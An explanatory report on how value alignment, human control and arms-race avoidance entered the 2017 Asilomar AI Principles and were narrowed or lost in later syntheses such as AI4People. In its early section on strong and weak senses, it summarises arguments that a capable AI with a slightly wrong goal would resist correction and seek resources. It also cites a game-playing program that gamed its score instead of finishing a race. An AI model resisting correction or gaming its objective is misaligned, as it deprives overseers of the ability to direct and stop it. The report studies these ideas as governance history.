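# Why "Value Alignment" Entered Some Lists of AI Principles and Vanished from Others

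## What are AI principle lists, and what would count as an idea vanishing from them?

An AI principle list is a published set of short norms for how people should build, use or govern artificial intelligence. Such lists are usually what lawyers call soft law, meaning that an institution adopts them but no court enforces them. A list can be a single page, or a few paragraphs inside a national strategy of more than a hundred pages. Its clauses are mostly general ("AI systems should be transparent", for instance), which leaves much room for argument about what each one requires.

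Governments, companies, professional bodies, universities and campaign groups all write these lists. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them in *Artificial Intelligence*. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and the rest came from other issuers, including science foundations, a federation of trade unions and a political party. Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020), in *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, included more national strategies that discuss ethics among other topics, and the public sector issued 50 of their 88 documents. So who writes most of the lists depends on what counts as a list. The intended readers vary too. Of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or employees, 27 addressed several groups and 13 named no audience. A company instructing its own engineers has less reason to discuss the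 fate of humanity than a group of scientists appealing to the world's governments.

Nearly nine in ten of those 84 documents appeared after 2016. Jobin and colleagues attribute the surge to the growth of AI research and of the market for its products. *The Ethics of AI and the Moral Responsibility of Philosophers*, an organiser's account in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes how a 2016 seminar on AI ethics in New York drew a modest audience, while a two-day conference on the subject in New Orleans eighteen months later had standing room only. The article attributes this growth in interest partly to warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about dangers to humanity. If that is right, fear of catastrophe helped prompt the wave of documents, though many of them do not mention it.

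Schiff and colleagues also distinguish six motives that institutions had for publishing these documents: doing good, gaining a competitive advantage, planning inside the organisation, influencing the world outside it (by heading off regulation, for example), looking responsible and looking like a leader. They concede that they have no systematic method for telling which motive lies behind a given document. Still, some governments were open about wanting to look like leaders. Mexico took pride in being among the first ten countries with a national AI strategy, and the Indian government noted that the United States, Britain, France, Japan and China had published theirs and concluded that it should "take the plunge". Drafters in that position look closely at what others have already published, so an omission in an early list could spread without anybody deciding on it.

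### Strong and weak senses

A few early lists, most famously the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, included value alignment, human control and the avoidance of an arms race. Each of these phrases has a strong sense, about systems that could escape correction, and a weak sense, about ordinary products.

Value alignment is the demand that an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces concern about alignment to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they gave it. The paper also describes a more everyday failure, "social value misalignment", such as a language program that associates certain jobs with one sex, or software whose parole recommendations disadvantage black prisoners. *Steps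 Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) uses the term in this weaker, everyday sense when it gives breaches of fairness, privacy and safety norms as examples of misalignment. A faulty parole program does a lot of harm, but its owner can switch it off and retrain it.

The strong sense depends on an argument that Gabriel and Ghazavi draw from the work of Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, and anything more capable. Bostrom's first premise is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a more intelligent machine won't necessarily have better goals. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and to acquire money and computing power, since these help with nearly everything. Together, these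 premises imply that a very capable system with a slightly wrong objective has a reason to resist correction, even without malice.

The underlying fault is the same in both senses. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of a program that its designers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This caused little concern because someone could stop the game.

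People who agree that AI needs aligning may still disagree about whether to align it with a user's instructions, the intentions behind them, preferences or values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning. It also repeats a charge by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that talk of misaligned AI as a threat to human survival helps developers evade accountability. A drafter might avoid the phrase for either reason and still accept much of what it stands for.

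Human control is the demand that people decide what they delegate to AI and can stop or correct it. Human oversight is narrower and means that a person monitors a system's particular decisions or can review them. Much of the vocabulary of oversight comes from older technology. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where human responses are used as training material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the human "on the loop", who steps in when something looks wrong, and the human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall results. According to the same paper, engineers designed all these arrangements for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories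 and hands the result to a person.

That is control in the weak sense, and even this is hard to achieve. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a clerk who rubber-stamps every output is in the loop without overseeing anything. It defines a real overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the job and in a position to monitor the system and intervene.

People lose control of an AI system, in the strong sense, when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut it down. Specialists define this loss of control differently. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and singled out two that came from large consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not imply that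 the loss is permanent. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment by a large panel of experts, also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) would greatly widen the idea. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. This is a useful reminder of what is at stake for people and a fair objection to any sharp line between strong and weak. But the definition is too broad for sorting clauses, since almost any sentence about human agency would count as one about control.

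Arms-race avoidance covers two demands: that states not compete in autonomous weapons, and that developers, whether companies or countries, not cut safety in a race to build AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military race and the corporate race as parts of a single danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how rivals who place an enormous value on building AI first would leave less time for alignment research and draw people and money away from it. In its account, they may also come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control because coming second looks worse.

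The division into strong and weak fits this idea less neatly. A drone that kills exactly the people its commander wants dead remains under the commander's control, but it is hardly an ordinary product. States might want to limit such weapons without considering superintelligence at all. The two demands are connected in practice, because military competition also creates pressure to skimp on testing, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes. Other writers reject the label altogether. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) notes that competition over AI is often said not to be an arms race, but argues that it can still be a security dilemma, in which each state makes the others less safe by trying to protect itself. So a text can lack the words "arms race" because its drafters disliked the metaphor.

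In their strong senses, the three ideas form one argument about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, up to extinction. A race leaves too little time for alignment, a capable and misaligned system resists correction, and once people cannot correct it, there is no obvious limit to the damage. Without the assumption that a system could ever resist correction, the three ideas become rather modest requests to treat customers fairly, let the clerk overrule the computer, and test the product before selling it.

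### How to label a clause

This report uses four labels to describe what happens to an idea in a text. The idea is *kept* if the text includes the demand in its strong sense, or in words broad enough to cover that sense. It is *narrowed* if the text includes only the weak sense, or only part of the demand, such as oversight in place of control. It is *absent* if the text doesn't include the demand in any wording. It is *removed* if an earlier draft or edition contained it but the final text does not.

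Suppose a list contains the clause "Operators can override the system." The natural label for human control is "narrowed," because the clause covers only operators, doesn't address whether anyone should have delegated the task at all, and uses a word, "override," that usually means replacing one output with another, as a loan officer might do with a credit score. An opponent could fairly answer that whoever can override every output can in effect stop the system, and label the idea "kept." The surrounding text may settle the matter. The clause presumably covers systems that might resist shutdown if the same list discusses them, but not if all the list's examples are credit scores. The clause also states as fact that operators can override the system, while the strong worry about human control is that they will one day be unable to.

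Another example is "AI must reflect human values, including fairness and privacy." A keyword search would count value alignment as kept. By its meaning, the clause is closer to narrowed, because a product team can test for both of the values it names and nothing in it concerns the goals a system pursues. But "including" leaves the list of values open, so a determined reader could still read the strong sense into it.

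A third invented clause is "Developers will not lower safety standards in order to reach the market first". The same search would miss arms-race avoidance here because the clause contains neither "arms" nor "race", even though it nearly defines one of the two forms of that idea. The label "kept" seems right if the document deals with highly advanced AI, and "narrowed" if it deals with shopping assistants.

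Meaning is therefore a better guide than vocabulary, but interpreting it requires judgement. The same words can mean different things to different groups. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities concerned with AI agents and found "human control" in all of them. In some, it meant limits on what an agent may do, while in others it meant legitimacy, identity and accountability.

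Researchers who survey many lists also need a threshold for how much text counts as including an idea, particularly in a synthesis, which merges the lists into a few common categories. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), two people scored each topic as absent, minor or substantive and then reconciled their scores. A single sentence in a one-page code could count as substantive. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least a paragraph, except in texts so short that they contain only brief mentions.

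The choice of threshold affects which ideas count as absent. Hagendorff concluded that none of his 21 guidelines discusses a malevolent AGI or existential threats. But his sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which mentions existential risks by name, and OpenAI's charter, which is entirely about AGI. Calling these topics absent looks wrong, even if a mention is not a discussion and "malevolent" is a demanding word, because both texts have fewer than 700 words by his own count, and his exception was for such short texts.

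### Why absence is weaker evidence than removal

An idea can be dropped only from a list that once contained it. If a list never did, its drafters may have rejected the idea, but they may equally have thought it outside their remit, copied an older list that lacked it, or never heard of it. The finished text looks the same in every case. If an association of radiologists publishes principles for diagnostic software that don't mention arms races, the omission is evidence of very little. An omission is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice when the drafters clearly knew of the idea, for example because they cite a list that contains it, but the choice is still an inference.

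To show that an idea was removed from a list, one needs a draft, an earlier edition, or an account from someone who was present when it was written to compare with the final text. The *International AI Safety Report* is not a principle list, but its definition of loss of control shows why. The 2025 definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, has "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Someone who read only the later edition would not know that the wording had changed. Surveys can leave their readers in the same position. Schiff and colleagues' 2021 study included only the latest version of any document within its time frame, which sensibly avoids counting a text twice but hides every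 removal between versions.

Removal is also limited as evidence, because it shows that somebody made a choice but not why. An editor may have cut a sentence for length or thought that another clause already covered it. Under a consensus rule, which requires that no member, or almost none, objects to a text, a single objector can strike out a sentence that everyone else wanted. Insiders can sometimes supply the reason, but they have reputations to protect, and those who won the argument will describe it differently from those who lost. Many institutions never publish their drafts, so some of the texts labelled "absent" are probably removals that outsiders can't see.

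## How did these ideas get into the Asilomar principles of 2017?

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short norms for AI research and policy, including value alignment, human control and the avoidance of competitive races. Participants in an invitation-only conference approved them in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The Future of Life Institute hosted the conference. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up this non-profit in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. By the time of the conference, the institute had been working on closely related questions for two years.

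### The meeting and the letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, company founders, economists and lawyers to San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission. Most of the programme dealt with jobs, the law and the prospects for human-level AI. The speakers on one afternoon, including Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn, discussed the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly surpass people. Tallinn also helped pay for the meeting, as did the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which he had co-founded.

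The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter whose signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which the institute explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That phrase covers both a program that crashes and a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and people with very different worries signed the letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists more than 70 early signatories, including all three founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. The total later passed 8,000.

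Ó hÉigeartaigh, the director of the Cambridge centre, explained in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but that people needed that time to learn how to design systems they could understand and control. He added that the public needed to be represented in the decisions. Critics of Asilomar later made the same point against its organisers.

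In July 2015 the institute published a second open letter, whose signatories warned against a military AI arms race and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The Asilomar principles included the causes of both letters, though neither cause depends on the other.

### Drafting by survey

The organisers started from what others had proposed. Gizmodo mentions earlier efforts from the White House, a Stanford University study and the engineers' association IEEE, whose drafts were still at an early stage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI and looked for overlaps to reduce it to a set of principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference, received suggestions for changes and additions, and revised the list significantly.

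At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They improved some principles, wrote several new ones and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each of which at least 90% of the participants supported.

Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by a blogger who attended, describes a lunch session where groups discussed the principles, which the blogger considered mostly "generic platitudes". At the blogger's table, a Harvard professor calmly led the group through the moral reasoning behind each one. Elsewhere, people rolled their eyes or became very emotional, and some tables reportedly "did everything short of come to blows".

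Attendees could object to wording and plainly did. It is harder to establish what they objected to, because the institute's account leaves out the earlier drafts, the rejected versions and the vote on each principle. If somebody had proposed a principle on shutting systems down and 85% had supported it, the account would not show it.

### Who was there

IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, puts the number of participants at 150, and *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about as many names. The founders of DeepMind came, as did Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and senior people from Google, Apple and IBM. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and many of their colleagues represented the small field that studies existential risk. All three co-founders of CSER gave talks or sat on panels (CSER, 2017). But the guests also included Anthony Romero of the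 American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who are known for their work on the harm AI already does.

Most attendees were American or European. According to Slate Star Codex, some had good connections in their own governments but realised during talks about arms races that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) objects that the public had no part in setting the agenda and that leading critics such as Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble were absent. The complaint is fair but overstated. The paper lists Whittaker as absent, although the caption to the institute's group photograph names her, and it puts attendance at over 1,000, which seems too high for a private meeting.

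The conference also came right after a two-day workshop for researchers funded by the institute. According to Conn's programme, they gave talks on value learning (how a machine might work out what people want) and on control, and held a panel on whether self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. Musk and Tallinn helped sponsor the conference, and both sat on its superintelligence panel.

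### What the principles require

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Principle 10, in the second part, covers value alignment. It applies to "highly autonomous" systems, which designers should build so that "their goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. This is the strong sense of value alignment, since it concerns what a system pursues as well as what it outputs. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the principles, told the institute that robots would not revolt but would "just try to optimize whatever we tell them to do".

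Principle 11, Human Values, is a weaker requirement that AI be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Some readers immediately confused it with the value alignment principle. Gizmodo quoted principle 11 in full and described it as the concept known as value alignment.

Under Principle 16, Human Control, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI ..." in order to accomplish objectives that humans have chosen. The principle omits another part of human control, which is stopping or correcting a system after delegating to it.

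Principle 22 partly covers what principle 16 leaves out. It applies to systems that recursively improve themselves, with each version producing a better one, and to systems that copy themselves. Where this could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity, such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The drafters did not specify the measures. Together, principles 16 and 22 are enough to count human control as kept. A later drafter who borrowed only principle 16 would have a much milder demand, since a bank could meet it by holding a meeting before buying the software.

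Under Principle 19, Capability Caution, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts do not agree. The principle rules out the argument that nobody needs to plan for AGI because it will never arrive, but it contains no forecast of AGI.

The list has two principles about races, one for each of the demands that arms-race avoidance covers. Principle 5, Race Avoidance, is listed under research issues: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 18, AI Arms Race, is listed under ethics and values: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Principle 18 doesn't name who should act, though states would have to do most of the work of avoiding a race, and it doesn't depend on advanced AI. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI who signed the principles, told the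 institute that militaries were about to field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians.

Neither principle directly covers a race between governments to build AGI, unless a national programme counts as a team. Principle 23 comes closest, because it requires superintelligence to benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", which would make winning such a race less valuable.

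Even people close to the process conflated the two principles on races. Asked about principle 5 in Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin, who had attended the conference, replied that an arms race is bad. In another interview in the Future of Life Institute's series, a question about the same principle led to a discussion of warfare and then of superintelligence as the product of an arms race. Anyone who asks whether a later list kept "the Asilomar principle on races" therefore has to decide which of the two they mean.

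### Why nine in ten agreed

These ideas met a 90% threshold at Asilomar, though rules requiring broad agreement helped keep them out in other institutions, probably because the institute chose the voters. Some voters held grants from the institute for work on value learning and control, the institute's sponsors were worried about superintelligence, and no government had sent a delegation with instructions to protect the country's freedom of action.

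Yet enough doubters probably attended to block a principle. If all 150 participants answered the final survey, 16 could have blocked any clause by withholding support, and Slate Star Codex reports that many of the eminent researchers present were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. The selection of participants alone does not explain why the doubters accepted the principles.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, attended the conference and signed the principles, then told the institute that Capability Caution bothered him. As a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions, so he had to agree with the principle as written. But he disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of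 Louisville, defended the principle by comparing it to cryptography, where people plan for the worst case and lose nothing if it never comes. Although both men could sign the principle, this comparison does not really answer Weld's complaint that attention is limited.

Other principles have the same feature. Somebody who thinks recursive self-improvement is impossible can support strict controls on it without conceding that it could happen. Somebody who distrusts other people's values can support alignment with "human values", since the phrase doesn't specify whose. Aguirre treated such vagueness as an advantage at that stage. The first principle calls for "beneficial intelligence", and he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." The procedure also helped, because a group that disliked one wording could put another to the vote.

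Agreeing also carried little risk. Nobody at Asilomar was voting on behalf of a state, and the list had no enforcement behind it. A professor who ticks a box in a conference survey makes only a weak personal commitment and binds nobody else, whereas a diplomat who accepts a phrase may hear it quoted against her government for years.

The selection of participants probably mattered most in deciding what reached the ballot. An ordinary group of computer scientists in 2017 would hardly have thought of writing a clause on self-improving machines. Loose wording and low stakes largely explain why the clause then received 90% support. Without the votes on each version, it is impossible to measure how much each factor mattered. Slate Star Codex was wary of reading much into the unanimity, observing that the conference persuaded everyone that everyone valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely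 constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### Doubts about the list

The most common objection to value alignment was that nobody had decided which values to use. Lin told Gizmodo that participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are, and that an AI aligned perfectly with the wrong ones would be a terrible technology or even a weapon. Bill Hibbard, an AI safety researcher, raised the same problem from outside in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), writing that people have conflicting interests and that the list gives no method for balancing them. The drafters had conceded the point, since principle 2 includes the choice of values among the "thorny questions" that deserve research funding. That was honest, but it means that designers following principle 10 must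 align AI with values that, by the drafters' own admission, nobody has yet identified.

Hibbard had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, and he refused to sign the principles. He welcomed the one on weapons, having signed a 2015 letter about them, but thought the drafters had overlooked two other arms races. An economic one could leave the owners of large AI systems enormously rich while everyone else lived on subsistence payments. In a political one, rival campaigns would use AI companions to manipulate opinion. He wanted the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system made public. He answered the objection that this would teach criminals how to build their own by saying that they would still need data and large amounts of computing power, which governments could detect. The principles call for much less disclosure. They require an explanation when an AI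 system causes harm or plays a part in a court's decision, and they encourage transparency among researchers.

Lin supported the list as "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier ones, but in his interview with Conn he questioned several clauses. He doubted that people must always keep meaningful control, and gave the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a wreck. When a human driver swerves into someone, it is an accident, but the car is following a program, so the harm looks premeditated and it becomes unclear who is responsible. The clause on human control can accommodate this, because letting the car swerve is itself a decision to delegate, but it doesn't specify which decisions people should keep.

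Principle 21 calls for efforts against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin objected on mathematical grounds, asking what would happen if the probability were 0.000001%. For eight billion people, that one-in-a-hundred-million chance amounts to 80 expected deaths, about as many as die on American roads in a day, which seems manageable. But the principle leaves open whether to count everyone who would otherwise have been born. If they are included, the expected loss may be enormous however small the probability, and "commensurate" could then justify almost any effort.

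Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher on the scientific organising committee, thought the value alignment principle was too narrow. She told the institute that the principle should also apply where AI works closely with people and a human makes the final decision. Her proposal would have extended it to many ordinary products. This is an early sign that supporters of value alignment could push it towards the weak sense for good reasons.

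Later critics attacked the list as a whole. In June 2018 the Federation of German Scientists published a critical assessment, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues' *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. Blue and Hogan cite it for a fuller account of how vague and inconsistent the principles are, and they add examples of their own, noting that "undirected" intelligence might still be beneficial. Their main argument concerns the model for the 2017 meeting, the 1975 gathering of biologists. Those biologists discussed laboratory hazards that they understood, and most of them worked with public money. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, later warned that such self-governance comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. By that standard, Asilomar in 2017 was a poor place to settle how governments should treat the industry. This does not make the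 principles wrong, and some of them, such as the one on corner-cutting, would if enforced be inconvenient for the companies that attended.

### Signatures and two votes in California

When GeekWire reported the list's release, more than 800 people had signed it, including Hawking, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300 signatures. By August 2018 there were more than 3,800, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which describes the list as the most widely adopted of its kind. The institute names research leaders at several large companies among the supporters, but they signed as individuals.

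California endorsed the principles through ACR 215, a resolution by Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August. In the California State Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), legislators expressed support for all 23 principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related policy. The resolution was not binding, and nobody voted against it. Kiley argued that the endorsement would help "reinforce California's competitive edge", which is an odd reason to support the list because two of its principles oppose races.

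An elected legislature had thus accepted value alignment, human control and both race principles without changing a word. This is some evidence that people outside a hand-picked audience would approve them, but it is weak because legislators were voting on the whole package and had no occasion to argue over single clauses.

A second resolution, in 2023, gives a better idea of how legislators read the principles. Its sponsor, Assemblyman Hoover, said they included "safety, fairness, privacy, and accountability". Fairness is not one of the 23, and he mentioned neither alignment nor control. In *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that the measure did not deal specifically with the "existential threat" then in the news, although the same document reprints principle 21, which names existential risks. No organisation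 registered support or opposition. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly passed the resolution 74 to 0, but it got no further than a Senate committee.

The 2023 text lists 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others as signatories, 5,720 in all. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's own page still showed the same total, so either the signing had stopped or the count was no longer updated. The principles on that page have the same wording as the text that California's legislators copied. The drafters had made no provision for updates, but others used the list to draw up new ones, as the European project AI4People did in 2018. The institute quoted principle 20, on the importance of planning for advanced AI, in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Principle 23 allows superintelligence if it serves widely shared ideals and all of humanity,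 but in a 2025 statement the institute went further and called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

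## What happened to the ideas when researchers merged the lists?

By 2018 there were more lists of AI principles than one person could comfortably read. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of them at Harvard University, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that she seemed to hear of a new one every other day. She recognised some of the vocabulary each time but couldn't tell how similar the documents were, and she wanted "some kind of yardstick". Several groups of researchers built one. An official or an engineer could then read a single synthesis instead of dozens of lists, but would see only the ideas that the researchers had kept when they merged the lists.

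To synthesize the lists, researchers first choose which documents to include. They label the relevant passages with short codes, sort the codes into a few categories, and count how many documents contain each category. They then publish the most frequent categories as the principles the lists share. Suppose a bank's code of conduct lets customers challenge a refused loan. A coder may label that clause "redress", which goes into the category "justice and fairness", and the bank's document adds one to the total for justice. This loses little of the clause's meaning. A clause on the goals of a superintelligent machine is more likely to be lost, because the coders may have no category for it, in which case it isn't counted.

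### Five principles, four of them from medicine

The European institute Atomium-EISMD launched a project called AI4People in February 2018 to lay the foundations for what it called a "Good AI Society". Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired its committee of experts. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, decided against writing yet another list and merged six existing ones:

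- the Asilomar principles
- the Montreal Declaration, from the University of Montreal
- the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics
- five principles from a committee of the British House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, researchers and campaign groups

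A year later, Floridi and Cowls (2019) published a revised version of the analysis in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They said they had wanted recent documents about AI's effect on society as a whole, from reputable organisations of at least national scope.

Floridi and Cowls drew 47 principles from the six documents. They left out the five Asilomar principles listed under "research issues" because these concern the practicalities of AI development in universities and industry, and they used only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. Asilomar still supplied 18 of the 47 principles, more than a third, so being outnumbered by other documents does not fully explain what happened to its ideas in the synthesis.

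Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 with four standard principles of medical ethics. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means doing no harm. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about treatment, and justice mainly concerns who gets the benefits. They chose medical ethics because they thought bioethics was the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new forms of agents, patients and environments. The four principles fit well, but all six documents also included the idea that people should be able to understand AI systems and hold somebody to account for them, which none of the four covers. Floridi and Cowls therefore added a fifth principle, explicability, and concluded that the five cover all 47.

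The four principles of medical ethics suit many uses of AI. If a hospital buys a program that reads scans, it makes sense to ask whether the program helps or harms patients, whether they consented, and who gets access to it. But in medicine the principles govern the doctor, because a drug has no aims of its own. Value alignment concerns the aims of the AI system itself, and a framework for judging what doctors do has no obvious place for it. The four principles also offer little guidance on rivalry between hospitals, let alone between armies.

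Floridi and his colleagues came close to raising the first difficulty. They observed that the six documents leave it unclear whether the people developing AI or the technology itself should do no harm, "whether it is Frankenstein or his monster". In 2018 they answered that there was no need to choose, because the point is to prevent harm from both human intent and the unpredicted behaviour of machines. The 2019 paper repeats the question without that answer.

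### Where the Asilomar principles went

The two papers treat the Asilomar principles on alignment, control, races and advanced AI very unevenly.

| Asilomar principle | Category in the framework | Treatment in the 2018 and 2019 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Race Avoidance | None | Floridi and Cowls excluded it before the comparison |
| 10, Value Alignment | Not stated | Neither paper mentions it |
| 16, Human Control | Autonomy | Both papers quote it |
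| 18, AI Arms Race | Non-maleficence | Both papers name it |
| 19, Capability Caution | Non-maleficence | The 2018 paper quotes part of it; the 2019 paper has only its title, in a heading |
| 21, Risks (catastrophic and existential) | Not stated | Neither paper mentions it |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Non-maleficence | Both papers name it as a threat |

Race Avoidance, the principle against cutting corners on safety, was dropped because the drafters at Asilomar had listed it among the five research issues. It is reasonable to leave a principle about research culture out of a framework for society, but skimping on safety tests to finish first affects people outside the laboratory. The principle on weapons was listed under "ethics and values" and stayed in. Both papers shorten it to a warning about "an AI arms race" and omit the lethal autonomous weapons it was about, so a reader could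 easily mistake it for Race Avoidance.

Human control survived the merger best. Floridi and his colleagues used the Asilomar clause on delegation as evidence for autonomy. They went further than the clause by writing that people should be able to take back any decision they have delegated, and gave the example of a pilot who turns off the automatic pilot and flies the aeroplane again. That is broad enough to count as keeping the idea, but it assumes that the switch works. They also allowed people to give up a decision where efficacy "may outweigh the loss of control over decision-making". Loss of control here is something a person knowingly accepts for a better result, while the specialists who use the phrase today mean almost the opposite.

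The category's name is narrower than the explanation under it. A reader who sees only the word "autonomy" will probably think of a person's right to make choices, as a patient does, and not of humanity's ability to stop a machine. The 2018 paper had a better name in one of its own headings. It describes four opportunities that AI offers, each with a matching risk, and one is headed "Increasing Societal Capabilities, Without Reducing Human Control". The section under that heading covers the risk that people may delegate important decisions to systems and then lose the ability to monitor those systems or correct their errors. A few pages later, the paper treats control as an instance of autonomy.

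The synthesis puts recursive self-improvement under non-maleficence, which separates it from the rest of the Asilomar case for human control. It describes self-improvement as a danger but omits the strict controls that the Asilomar drafters had demanded.

The original Capability Caution principle is that people should not assume they know the upper limits of future AI. The 2018 paper describes this as a need for caution around those limits and groups it with privacy and the misuse of technology. By 2019 only the words "Capability Caution" remained, in the heading on non-maleficence, and the text below the heading didn't explain them. Someone who had never read the Asilomar list would naturally take them as advice to be careful about building capable systems. That may be good advice, but a person could follow it and still assume that AGI is impossible, which is the kind of assumption the original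 principle warns against.

Value alignment was among the 47, so the claim that the five principles capture all of them includes it. That claim is hard to check because neither paper assigns the 47 to categories one by one. Value alignment could fall under beneficence, since a system that shares human values would presumably do good, or under non-maleficence, because misaligned systems are dangerous. It might also fall under autonomy, if the values in question are the ones people choose. But each of these principles covers a consequence of alignment rather than the requirement that a system's goals match somebody's values. For example, a badly aligned system might do no harm for years because it lacks the opportunity, while a system that faithfully pursues its owner's goals might do a great deal of harm to everyone else.

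Francesca Rossi, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had helped to organise the Asilomar conference and had wanted its principle on value alignment to apply more widely, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. The paper does recommend public consultation "to ensure alignment with societal values", but only for decisions about which tasks to delegate. Perhaps the authors thought of alignment as a technical means to several of their ends, and so had no reason to list it separately. The project's purpose may also have mattered. The paper treats the underuse of AI, out of "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns or excessive reaction", as a serious problem, and a group with that worry would have had little wish to dwell on extinction.

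Floridi and Cowls summarized their results in a grid, with a row for each document and a column for each of the five principles. Asilomar has a mark in every column, as do the guidelines by the European Commission's expert group, of which Floridi was a member, and the 2019 recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The grid would look the same if the Asilomar principles had not mentioned value alignment or existential risk.

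### What the large surveys counted

Six documents are a small sample. Other researchers collected many more, and they differed in how they read them.

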